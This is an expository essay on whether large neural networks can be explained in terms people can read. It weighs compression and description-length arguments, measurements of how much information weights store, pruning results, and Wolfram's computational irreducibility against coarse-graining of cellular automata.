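# Can high-dimensional systems be explained in terms people can read? The case for and against

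## What is being explained, and what "human-readable" asks for

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, up to trillions in the biggest systems. Engineers write the code for the arithmetic, but an automatic procedure sets the numbers from examples, so nobody chooses them or can say offhand what any one of them is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behavior by the computations inside it. People disagree about whether this can succeed with large networks. Some think that no account short enough to read could explain how such a system works. Others answer that people can understand it part by part, or that an explanation can be useful without being short or complete.

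The problem is odd because nothing in a network is hidden. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and that the trained network consists of millions of numbers, all open to inspection. They wrote that even with this complete description, neither they nor anyone they knew felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

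### A network with six weights

Take a toy spam filter that receives two numbers about an email: *a*, the count of exclamation marks, and *b*, which is 1 if the sender is in the user's address book and 0 otherwise. A middle layer turns these into two new numbers, replacing any negative result with zero:

h₁ = max(0, 1·a − 2·b)

h₂ = max(0, 0.5·a + 1·b)

The last step combines them into a spam score:

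score = 2·h₁ − 0.4·h₂

The six multipliers (1, −2, 0.5, 1, 2 and −0.4) are the weights, also called parameters, and they are the same for every email. The values h₁ and h₂ are activations, which the network computes separately for each email. An email with three exclamation marks from a known sender gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 2.5 and a score of 1.

Suppose that email was legitimate and should have scored 0. Training moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and weights that affect the error more move further. To keep the sums short, suppose only the last two weights move and the step size is 0.1. Then 2 becomes 1.9, −0.4 becomes −0.65, and the same email scores 0.275. Real training adjusts all the weights over an enormous number of examples, and the weights stay fixed after it ends.

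*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the contents of memory while the program runs. A weight describes how one activation affects another, so it means nothing to a reader who does not know what those activations stand for. The 2 in the spam filter, for example, is only a number until someone works out that h₁ tracks something like "more excitement than this sender's standing excuses".

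### Three things called dimension

The dimension of something is how many numbers it takes to specify it. In the spam filter, an input has dimension two, the activations of the middle layer have dimension two, and the weights have dimension six. In a large network all three dimensions are large, and people call the network "high-dimensional" because of any one of them, but they cause different problems.

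The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the input's dimension, meaning that each added dimension multiplies the total. If each input number can take ten values, two numbers allow 100 combinations, three allow 1,000, and *n* allow 10ⁿ. Even a tiny picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, has 784 dimensions and 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros. No one could understand a network by going through every possible input and noting what the network does with it.

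Almost all of those pictures are static, but Olah thinks that even the realistic ones are far too varied, since an arbitrary object could enter any photograph from any side. He once had some hope that considering only realistic inputs would solve the problem. Now he turns, as programmers do, to the finite description that covers every input. Adding two 20-digit numbers involves 10⁴⁰ possible inputs, yet children can learn the rule because it does not grow with the number of cases it covers. A network's weights are likewise a finite description of everything it does. The huge input space therefore does not by itself make a network inexplicable, but explaining the network then depends on whether anyone could read the weights.

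### How long a reading would take

A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and put the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At about six characters a word, including the space, that is a little over 1,400 bytes a minute. Rounding up to 1,500, a terabyte would take about 667 million minutes to read, or about 1,270 years without sleep. Even this estimate is too low, because it assumes people can read weights as quickly as letters in familiar words.

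A 100,000-word book holds about 600 kilobytes of text and takes seven hours to read. A book-length account of the network would be around 1.7 million times smaller than its weights.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) describes the strictest standard, under which a person can contemplate the entire model at once and step through every calculation behind a prediction "in reasonable time". Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is limited enough that people can only disagree by a few orders of magnitude. A model that takes twelve centuries to step through fails wherever the limit is set within that range. A linear formula with enough inputs or a deep enough decision tree also fails, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow than either.

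A looser standard requires only that each part of a model have an intuitive meaning, whether or not anyone can understand the whole. The case for understanding large networks part by part relies on this standard. Lipton warns that the meaning of a part can be fragile. In a simple formula for flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Another looser standard requires an understanding of the training procedure but not of the trained model.

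### Description length

The reading-time figure is for the weights as they stand, but something can often be described in less space than it takes to write out in full. The description length of something is the number of bits needed to state it in a given language to a given reader.

A string of 1,000 letters, each A or B, takes 1,000 bits to write out, one per letter. If the string runs ABABAB to the end, "repeat AB 500 times" describes it in 19 characters, or 152 bits at eight bits each. If ten of the letters break the pattern, the rule still works with a list of exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify one position in a thousand, so the list takes about 100 bits and the whole description about 252. With a hundred exceptions, the list alone takes 1,000 bits, so copying out the string is shorter unless the writer knows a more compact way to list the exceptions.

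Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, give the general form. A model M compresses the data D if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

where L is length in bits, L(M) is the cost of stating the model, and L(D|M) is the cost of stating whatever the model leaves over. Their example is astronomy. Tycho Brahe left a thick catalog of planetary positions, Johannes Kepler replaced most of it with three laws and a few numbers per planet, and Isaac Newton's laws then covered moons and comets too. When the thing to explain is a network, D is its behavior, M is the proposed explanation, and L(D|M) is the price of the unexplained remainder. Quoting the length of an explanation without that second term makes it look better than it is.

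How long an explanation is depends on what the reader already knows. Kepler's laws are short for someone who knows what an ellipse is. In Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure, the reader is a computer, and the complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Changing the programming language changes that length by at most the length of a translator between the two languages. For a person, the equivalent of the translator is everything they must learn first, which may well be longer than the explanation.

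The shortest vocabulary isn't necessarily the easiest to use, either. Queloz and Beckmann cite the Sheffer stroke, a logical operator written ↑ and meaning "not both", from which one can build all the others. Using only this operator turns "A or B" into (A↑A)↑(B↑B) and makes longer statements almost unreadable.

Compression can also shorten a description without explaining its subject. A stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalog in shorthand learns nothing about planets, because the shorthand exploits regularities in the notation. Zip compression does the same with any text. Brevity is therefore necessary for a compact explanation but not sufficient.

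Queloz and Beckmann also suggest why trained networks are so unreadable. People have to remember their models of the world, show others that they have them, and teach them, all of which favors a small L(M). Where predictive accuracy is the main pressure, Queloz and Beckmann expect what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complex for anyone to communicate. They argue from the social uses of the concept of understanding and offer no measurements of networks, so their suggestion is best taken as a plausible explanation of how networks become unreadable. It does not settle whether a shorter account of a given network exists.

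### What makes an explanation good

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network actually computes, and it has a weak and a strong form. Someone who experimented with the original spam filter might report that it computes 1.8·a − 4.4·b. This formula gives the exact score for every email from an unknown sender, and for every email from a known sender that has at least two exclamation marks. But it doesn't include h₁ or h₂, and it fails where h₁ hits zero. For an email from a known sender with one exclamation mark, the network gives −0.6 and the formula gives −2.6.

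Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call agreement in outputs behavioral faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness, which they consider the field's real goal, also requires the intermediate values implied by the explanation to be close to the network's activations at each layer, over some stated range of inputs. The formula above is behaviorally faithful on most emails but not explanatorily faithful on any. Someone who tested it only on strangers' emails would not have found where it fails.

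Faithfulness alone can't pick the best explanation, because a list of the network's weights would be perfectly faithful. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), collects other properties that philosophers of science have proposed as grounds for preferring one theory to another, which it calls explanatory virtues. The paper was motivated partly by a practical problem. Two research teams had explained how networks perform the same algorithmic task, and both explanations looked valid, but their mechanisms contradicted each other. As a test case, Ayonrinde and Jaburi grade what they call the straightforward explanation, a printout of every calculation the network performs on an input.

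| Virtue | What it asks of an explanation | Does the full printout have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The observed behavior is probable if the explanation is true | Yes |
| Precision | Its predictions rule a lot out | Yes |
| Falsifiability | Some test could show it to be wrong | Yes |
| Consistency | It does not contradict itself | Yes |
| Simplicity | It has few entities, few bits, or a short program that generates it | No |
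| Unification | One account covers many different observations | No |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts data nobody had when they devised it | No |
| Hard to vary | Small edits make it fit worse or make it longer | No |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles | No |

They regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important criteria for choosing between explanations. The last comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who illustrates it with the seasons. A myth that blames winter on a goddess's grief would work as well with a different goddess and a different grief, whereas the explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis depends on every detail. The printout fails this criterion because slightly changing a single weight typically doesn't affect performance.

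The verdict on fruitfulness is more debatable. A printout for one email predicts nothing about the next, but anyone who runs the network can use the weights to predict the score of any email. The framework also does not specify how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, or which measure of simplicity to use, a question Ayonrinde and Jaburi list as open for the field.

Some of that openness probably can't be removed, because the answer depends on what the explanation is for. A researcher who wants to steer a network roughly needs a less detailed explanation than one who must guarantee that it is safe. In a medical case Lipton recounts, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk, presumably because hospitals had been treating them more aggressively. One sentence saying so is enough to keep a doctor from using the model to decide who gets care first,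 though it leaves nearly everything about the model unexplained.

### Four versions of the claim that it is futile

The claim that explaining large networks is futile can mean at least four things, each of which needs different evidence. Any of them might be true of a network as a whole but false of one of its behaviors.

The most sweeping version of the claim is that no compact explanation exists. Lillicrap and Kording lean this way. They expect broadly capable systems to be hard or impossible to compress to a small size, though they allow that someone may find an intermediate language for describing them. If no compact explanation exists, better methods and faster computers won't produce one, and we will have to settle for less than a compact account of the whole system.

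A weaker version of the claim is that a compact explanation exists but nobody can find it. The search might take longer than any computer could run, or researchers might have no reliable way to tell the right explanation from the wrong ones. The relevant evidence is about algorithms and their running times, and it does little to show whether networks are inherently messy.

Researchers could also find a short and faithful explanation that they cannot understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term alien concepts for concepts that a network's computation relies on and that nobody can translate into human terms. They call the conjecture that such concepts are rare or unimportant the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important about a network's behavior, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. They consider at least the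 weak form necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed, and they acknowledge that they offer no argument that it is true.

In the mildest version, people can find and understand an explanation but have no use for it. In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording judged that the methods available then gave practitioners too little understanding to improve a network's performance. But improving performance is only one possible use, and the doctor with the pneumonia model had a different one.

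## The argument that a trained network cannot be summarized in a short account

The broadest version of the futility claim is that no compact explanation of a large network exists. The main argument for it is that a network doing complicated things has to hold too much information to compress into a short account.

### From tic-tac-toe to Go

Lillicrap and Kording introduce the idea by comparing tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules in order of priority never loses. Nobody has a comparable list for Go. They think unbeatable play would need more rules than anyone can count, and that the rules have a heavy tail, meaning that after any small number of them, the rest still carry a lot of information about how to play better. They consider the long effort to distill Go into instruction books largely a failure.

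They also appeal to the size of Go. With 800 moves and 100 plausible choices at each, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ plausible games, and advice that rules out half of them is close to useless. This part of the argument is weak, because a game that can be played out in a huge number of ways can still have a simple solution. In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. The number of possible games grows without limit as the heaps get bigger, but one short rule of binary arithmetic gives perfect play for heaps of any size. Whether Go has a short summary depends on whether good moves follow a pattern short enough to state, and the evidence against such a pattern is that many people have looked for one without success.

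Everyday knowledge is less regular than either game. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children and clowns, and are red in a famous song. None of these facts follows from anything else, so people have to learn each one separately. People can recognize roughly 30,000 categories of objects and know a good deal about each. Most of the information in a working model of the world therefore has to come from the world, which Lillicrap and Kording consider too full of peculiarities to compress. A system with many abilities should be harder to compress than one that only plays Go or only labels photographs. Lillicrap and Kording accept that good short models exist for simple domains, such as the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns.

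### A terabyte and a kilobyte

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare file sizes. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory takes up perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They think it unlikely that anyone can distill the model's behavior by a factor of at least a billion. If someone could, they add, the model might be needlessly complex and could itself be orders of magnitude smaller.

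Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point in a 2018 interview. If there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, he said, the problem would have been solved "ages ago". This is good evidence that such rules are hard for people to find by hand, but weaker evidence that none exist, since a network might have found some that people missed. Hinton was also discussing why a network made a particular decision, which can have a simple explanation even if no simple rule covers every image.

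In particle physics, a neural network has outperformed rules that people could already read. When a top quark decays, it leaves a spray of other particles, and physicists have to work out from the spray what produced it. Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, describes how they traditionally look for signs they understand, such as evidence of a particle called the W boson. A neural network that learns from simulated data, without any built-in physics, does significantly better. Researchers can extract a handful of readable quantities from the network, but Schwartz maintains that the network always does better than those quantities alone and that its power lies in this margin, which he expects to grow.

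His short comment gives no figures for the margin, and his forecast relies on a comparison between parameter counts and brain synapses that he calls crude. He also worries that a machine may use concepts no human could grasp, so that even a one-line explanation would be as useless to us as a terabyte of weights. Physicists, by contrast, value symmetries and good notation partly because they make physics easier for human minds.

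### The argument in four steps

The compression argument is strongest when its parts are put together:

1. A large network's behavior depends on an enormous amount of information in its weights.
2. Most of that information records particulars of a complicated world, so nobody can restate it much more briefly.
3. An account of how the network works must include that information. If a short account could do without it and still reproduce the behavior, engineers could build a far smaller model from the account.
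4. A person can read and hold in mind only a short account.

It follows that no account a person can hold in mind explains how a large network works.

The human limit in step 4 is hard to dispute, but a kilobyte is a very strict limit. People learn complicated subjects from books, which hold hundreds of times as much text, though still far too little to contain a terabyte of weights.

### How much the weights hold

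File size overstates the information in a network if many of its weights are redundant. Engineers exploit redundancy by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantization), removing weights (pruning), or training a smaller network to imitate a larger one (distillation).

The survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that storing weights at 8 bits barely reduces performance, while 4 bits causes significant losses, especially on complex tasks. Weights are commonly stored at 16 bits, so half the file can be discarded with almost no loss in performance. Pruning is riskier because, according to the survey, performance collapses under aggressive pruning even when only a moderate share of the weights is removed.

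The damage also depends on what the model has to do. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, found that pruning does more harm to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, than it does on typical language modeling tasks. Part of the reason is that standard pruning methods are designed to preserve how the model processes its input and don't account for the working it writes. Accounting for both improved the results significantly, but losses remain. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), a pruned model lost 1.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 14.0 on AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. Someone who tested only its accuracy on GSM8K would conclude that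 the missing weights hardly mattered. But its working on those problems also roughly doubled in length, from 386 to 799 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves note that models often keep the same overall behavior after researchers remove entire layers. This suggests considerable redundancy, but far too little to close a billionfold gap. Even a thousandfold reduction would turn a terabyte into a gigabyte, which would take more than a year to read nonstop.

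A small file can still be unreadable. In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording reported that nobody could readily compress networks that classify everyday photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. They stressed that people could not understand even the compressed networks, though at four bytes each those numbers take up 400 kilobytes, less than a book.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured storage more directly in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained small language models on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from a list of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to record, so a sequence contains 704 bits, and because the tokens are random, a model can only memorize them. The researchers measured how much a trained model had memorized by calculating how many fewer bits someone would need to write down the sequences with its help.

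As the training set grew, this amount rose and then leveled off. For a network with 6.86 million weights, the limit was about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 sequences. Across the networks, it was about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

A trillion weights could hold 450 gigabytes at 3.6 bits each, about as much as the text of 750,000 books of 100,000 words each. Reading that much text nonstop at 250 words a minute would take about 570 years.

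This extrapolates far beyond the capacity experiments, whose networks had at most about 20 million weights. Morris and colleagues also call their figure a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the best use of the weights. On the other hand, capacity differs from how much a model memorizes from ordinary text. The models they trained on real text memorized particular passages until they reached capacity, then memorized less of them as they began to learn reusable patterns. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, as one of Meta's Llama 3 models was, can store about one bit per 520 tokens, so it can't hold most of its training text word for word.

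A different experiment gives a smaller total. For *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues made up as many as 49,920 random facts in the form of "Paris is the capital of France" and searched for the smallest network that could learn them all. On the larger sets of facts, these networks stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per weight, close to the earlier estimate of about 2 bits by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. At that rate, a trillion weights could hold roughly 255 to 274 gigabytes.

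Basareh and colleagues dispute the usual finding that the number of facts a network can store grows in proportion to its size. In their experiments, the number of activations per layer had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But this leaves out a table with one row of weights for every name, which contained 99% of all the weights in the largest case. With the table included, storage per weight levels off. Their result therefore doesn't support the idea that a trillion weights might hold only a little information, so step 1 looks sound.

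### Whether that information can be made shorter

As methods improve, models need fewer weights to learn some of what they learn. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) describes a steady rise in language models' capability per weight and attributes it to better data, algorithms and network designs. A model's size is therefore not a fixed minimum for achieving the same capabilities.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested whether the model size needed to store facts has also fallen. The test has 1,400 questions whose answers can't be deduced, such as the year a little-known institution opened. Recording such a year takes about nine bits, even if it is known to fall between 1500 and 2025. Li examined 100 models of known size, released between September 2023 and June 2026, and found that accuracy at a given size had risen by 0.13 percentage points a month, too little to distinguish from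 zero. If the size needed to store facts had fallen as fast as the size needed for general capability, accuracy would have risen by about 1.29 points a month. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that reward reasoning, accuracy at a given size rose by about 2 points a month.

This is good support for what Lillicrap and Kording claimed about balloons, but it covers only arbitrary facts, because Li excluded questions whose answers follow from a rule. The test also can't measure what share of a model's weights such facts take up. Refusals complicate the comparison too, since a model that declines to answer scores lower than one that stores the same facts but guesses.

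In some of the datasets that Basareh and colleagues built, many facts followed from others, as "B is A's sibling" follows from "A is B's sibling". For sets of 360 facts or more, learning these related facts took a smaller network than learning the same number of unrelated facts, but only after a thorough search for good training settings. So when a network stores related facts separately, the cause may be poor training rather than a lack of structure in the world.

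AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go, learned from the rules and its own practice games, without any human data, so what it learned did not come from a complicated world. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rules and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, yet the resulting networks are large. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, AlphaZero's weights contain very little information, because a short program can generate them by repeating the training.

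Finzi and colleagues think this answer misses what AlphaZero learned. They propose epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. An observer with unlimited power would need no rules of thumb to play perfect Go, because it could check every possible continuation. Any other player needs a great many, so the heavy tail in Go comes from the players' limits as well as from the game. Step 2 is right about arbitrary facts but doubtful as a claim about everything a network learns.

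### Whether a short explanation would give a smaller model

AlphaZero is also a counterexample to a simple reading of step 3. Its training recipe is short and, in principle, enough to reproduce the network, but doing so would require repeating all the training.

An explanation can also be short because it leaves out the stored facts. Suppose a model answers questions about capitals by finding the country in a stored table and reading off the city. This description may be correct, but a programmer could not build the table from it. In description-length notation, L(M), the length of the explanation, is small, but L(D|M), the length of what it leaves out, is large. A short explanation implies a small model only when both are small.

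An explanation may also be short because it relies on what its reader already knows. Someone who has worked with copy editors can understand "It fixes punctuation the way a copy editor would," but a computer would need to be told how copy editors fix punctuation.

Hendrycks and Hiscott can fairly conclude that nobody will write a paragraph from which a programmer could easily rebuild a large model. That doesn't rule out short explanations that people could understand but couldn't use to rebuild the model.

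Lillicrap and Kording respond to the problem by studying how networks learn. A few pages of code can specify a network's architecture (how its calculations fit together), its loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and its learning rule (how the weights change to reduce that error). Researchers who understand these can design variants and apply them to new problems, whereas the weights of a finished network are not much use beyond the task it already does. Lillicrap and Kording likewise advise neuroscientists to study how the brain learns to work rather than how it works. They expect the rules of learning and development to be much easier to state than the connections that result, and they doubt that a few variables could summarize a brain's complex abilities the way temperature and pressure summarize a gas.

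In *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) object that understanding a network's code is not the same as understanding the network. A programmer who makes a mistake in ordinary code can explain what it will affect and why, but someone who makes a mistake in a deep network's architecture often can't, and has to look for rules of thumb that happen to work. They suggest that someone with real understanding could hear that the best model for a task has 100 layers and reply that 101 would be better. They also question the emphasis on compactness, arguing that if a network had 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code, we would still understand the code better.

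Their standard is very demanding, since it requires a description at every possible level with no surprises left between levels, but the basic objection is sound. When the model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk, its training code would not have revealed the problem, because the misleading pattern came from hospital records. Knowing how networks learn helps people build more of them, but people also need to know what a particular network has learned.

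### Facts and the machinery that uses them

The more serious weakness in step 3 is the assumption that an explanation must repeat everything in the weights. A one-page summary of a large library would lose nearly all of its contents, but a page could explain the catalogue system well enough for a reader to find any book. Likewise, an account of how a network finds and combines facts might be much shorter than the facts themselves.

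The analogy works only if a network's machinery is at least partly separate from what it stores. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found evidence that it is. They divided some of the weights of a 7-billion-weight language model into directions, each a pattern of change across many weights at once. They ranked the directions by how sharply the model's error responds to a change along them, averaged over a large sample of text. Directions that matter for many texts therefore rank above those that matter for one memorized passage and hardly anything else.

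Merullo and colleagues then removed low-ranking directions from three layers and tested the model again.

| Task | Accuracy kept, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

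The model lost most of its ability to recite memorized passages but almost none of its ability to reason logically. On factual questions, accuracy fell most for the least common kinds. Accuracy at naming the head of a company fell by 78%, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely changed. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so it removed more than those passages.

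Other results support this. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) found that pruning and distillation damage a model's knowledge more than its reasoning. Li found that letting models reason before answering helped most with moderately obscure facts and made no difference with the most obscure ones. Reasoning seems to help a model retrieve facts it has stored, but it can't supply missing ones. The largest network that Basareh and colleagues trained learned 49,920 facts with only 4,617 weights outside its table of names. Training adjusts both groups of weights together, so the division between the shared part and the stored facts isn't perfect, but the result shows how small the shared part can be.

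A short account might explain how a network works even if no short account can include everything the network stores, which weakens the compression argument considerably. A person who understands how a model retrieves capitals doesn't need to memorize them, and can look up whichever one matters for a particular answer. A short account is less useful to someone who wants to predict every answer in advance, because for that purpose the stored facts are part of the behavior, including any rare cases that turn out to be dangerous.

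The machinery also hasn't been shown to be short. If it took up only 1% of a 450-gigabyte capacity, it would still fill 4.5 gigabytes, almost six years of reading. To fit in a 600-kilobyte book without further compression, it could take up no more than one part in 750,000 of that capacity. Nobody has measured the real share, which depends largely on whether the machinery consists of a few general mechanisms or many special ones.

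The arithmetic results suggest that at least some of a network's machinery is specialized. Merullo and colleagues' edited model wrote out the same working for one word problem as the original, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. They could not tell whether the original model had memorized sums or calculated them using directions that serve few other purposes. If other skills depend on similarly specialized mechanisms, a full account of the network would have to describe each mechanism.

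## The argument that explanations offer no shortcut and cannot be reliably found

Even if a network's workings could be described briefly enough for people to read, they might still have to run the network to learn what it will do. They might also be unable to find that description in a reasonable time, or they might find thousands that fit equally well.

### Processes that nobody can fast-forward

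A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can hold eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight outcomes, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A rule's name is its eight outcomes read as a binary number.

| Left neighbor, cell, right neighbor | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
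|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under rule 128, a cell stays 1 only if both its neighbors are 1, so a solid run of 1s loses a cell from each end at every step. A run of *w* cells has *w* − 2*t* cells left after *t* steps. This formula lets anyone predict, without simulating each step, that a run of a million cells will vanish after 500,000 steps.

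Under the cellular automaton rule 30, a single 1 grows into 111, then 11001, then 1101111, then 110010001, and the pattern soon looks random. Nobody knows a formula that gives the whole row after a million steps. In the 1980s, Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, conjectured from numerical experiments that most automata with such complicated behavior are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find their outcome faster than by running them.

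### Wolfram's trade-off

Wolfram has since extended the idea to neural networks. For *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he built simplified models of training. In one, each position in a grid applies one of two automaton rules, and that choice serves as a weight. Training switches the rule at a random position and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse.

Wolfram used this procedure to look for a pattern that starts from one cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. It succeeded easily, and different runs reached different solutions, most of which look complicated and accidental. He could build a simple solution by hand, by placing one instance of the second rule correctly, but random changes usually don't find it. He also looked for grids that compute a given logical function. He could translate the function's formula into a grid that people can follow, but that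 grid was considerably larger than the ones random changes produced.

Wolfram concludes that machine learning picks out complicated processes that happen to do what the trainer wants, rather than building mechanisms, so people can trace every step but shouldn't expect a higher-level account of why the whole thing works. He also infers that an understandable system has to be computationally reducible, which rules out most of what computation can do. He thinks machine learning probably wouldn't have had its successes under that constraint.

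Wolfram's experiments show only that trial and error tends to pass over readable solutions even where they exist. In the 50-step task the readable solution worked just as well, and for the logical function it took more space, so neither task requires an unreadable process. He also says "we can expect" the solutions to be irreducible but doesn't prove it. Networks trained to be sparse, with most of their weights at zero, test the trade-off more directly than these grids do.

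### Emergent orders, and agents in an environment

Soon after Wolfram's essay appeared, Dean Ball drew on it in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an article in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. It responds to a US Senate policy roadmap which suggested that opaque AI systems may be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works. Ball calls neural networks emergent orders, meaning organized systems that nobody organized, an idea he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's work on markets. Such systems come from a long search for whatever works, and Ball thinks they almost always resist rational explanation.

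Ball writes that if Wolfram is right, there seems to be a trade-off between a network's interpretability and its power. He expects engineers to make networks fairly, perhaps very, predictable, but possibly never perfectly so. He advises legislators that rules demanding perfect explainability are unlikely to age well.

That advice is sensible but needs little support, since hardly anything complicated has a perfect explanation. The step from "nobody designed it" to "nobody can explain it" is more doubtful. Ball's own examples of emergent order include crystals, and a small repeating unit describes most of a crystal's structure. He also welcomes mechanistic interpretability and admits that it had recently gone better than he would have guessed.

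Another version of the argument is about AI agents, systems that act in an environment over many steps. Each action changes the agent's surroundings, and the changed surroundings produce its next input. Even a complete account of the agent's internals might therefore not let anyone forecast its behavior, and the quickest way to find out what it does in an environment would be to run it there. Ecologists face a similar difficulty in forecasting what an invasive species will do. People who hold this view put more trust in simple measures that don't depend on detailed forecasts, such as limiting the actions an agent can take.

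### What irreducibility does not rule out

The usual definition of irreducibility concerns the long run. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld point out that the idea is imprecise for any fixed number of steps, because it's unclear how to compare running times on different machines. They therefore call a process irreducible if no computation of finite size can predict it as the number of steps grows without limit.

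A single pass through a network has a fixed number of steps, so it has no long run to predict. The spam filter does the same few multiplications for every email, and a standard language model applies the same stack of layers for every token it writes. But a fixed calculation can still lack a much quicker equivalent. And a model that writes thousands of tokens, feeding each one back in as input for the next, starts to resemble an automaton running for thousands of steps. This reply therefore works well for explaining one token, but much less well for forecasting what an agent will do over a month.

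Irreducibility also limits prediction more than it limits explanation. Rule 30 fits in a table with eight entries, and anyone who has read the table knows exactly how each row of the pattern is produced, even if they have to compute a million rows to see the last one. So an irreducible process can have a very short description, whereas large networks have none, according to the compression argument. Wolfram might fairly answer that the table doesn't explain why a particular pattern turns out to be useful. But someone investigating why an agent took one dangerous action needs an account of that decision, which they can have without being able to predict the agent's next thousand actions.

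### Predictable summaries of unpredictable systems

People rarely want to know every detail of a system's future, and a summary of an irreducible process can be easy to predict. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to find such summaries for all 256 rules.

Their method is a form of coarse-graining, the replacement of many detailed variables by a few summary variables. It groups the cells into blocks of *N* and replaces each block with a single coarse cell, which necessarily loses information. It then looks for a new rule for the coarse cells that satisfies

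C(*N* steps of the old rule) = one step of the new rule on C(the starting row)

where C is the operation that summarizes a row. In other words, running the detailed system and then summarizing it has to give the same result as summarizing first and running the simpler system. Israeli and Goldenfeld required this to hold exactly, for every starting row.

Rule 146 produces seemingly random patterns, but it has a simple summary. The summary replaces each block of three cells with one coarse cell, which is 1 only when all three cells are 1. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, which has a formula. A solid run of 3,000 ones that lines up with the blocks becomes 1,000 coarse ones, which disappear after 500 coarse steps, or 1,500 original steps. This prediction is exact, even if finding the finer pattern around the run requires working through all 1,500 steps.

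Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image or color-swapped versions, and the researchers didn't know whether more computing power would have helped. Even where they succeeded, the result wasn't necessarily predictable, because a coarse-graining only has to be smaller than the original. Rule 105, for example, becomes rule 150, which is about as complex.

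A predictable summary can also be worthless. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a perfectly predictable summary of rule 110, the only one of the 256 elementary cellular automata that they knew had been proven irreducible. The summary tracks the pattern 01010, which rule 110 never generates, so the pattern is always absent after the first step.

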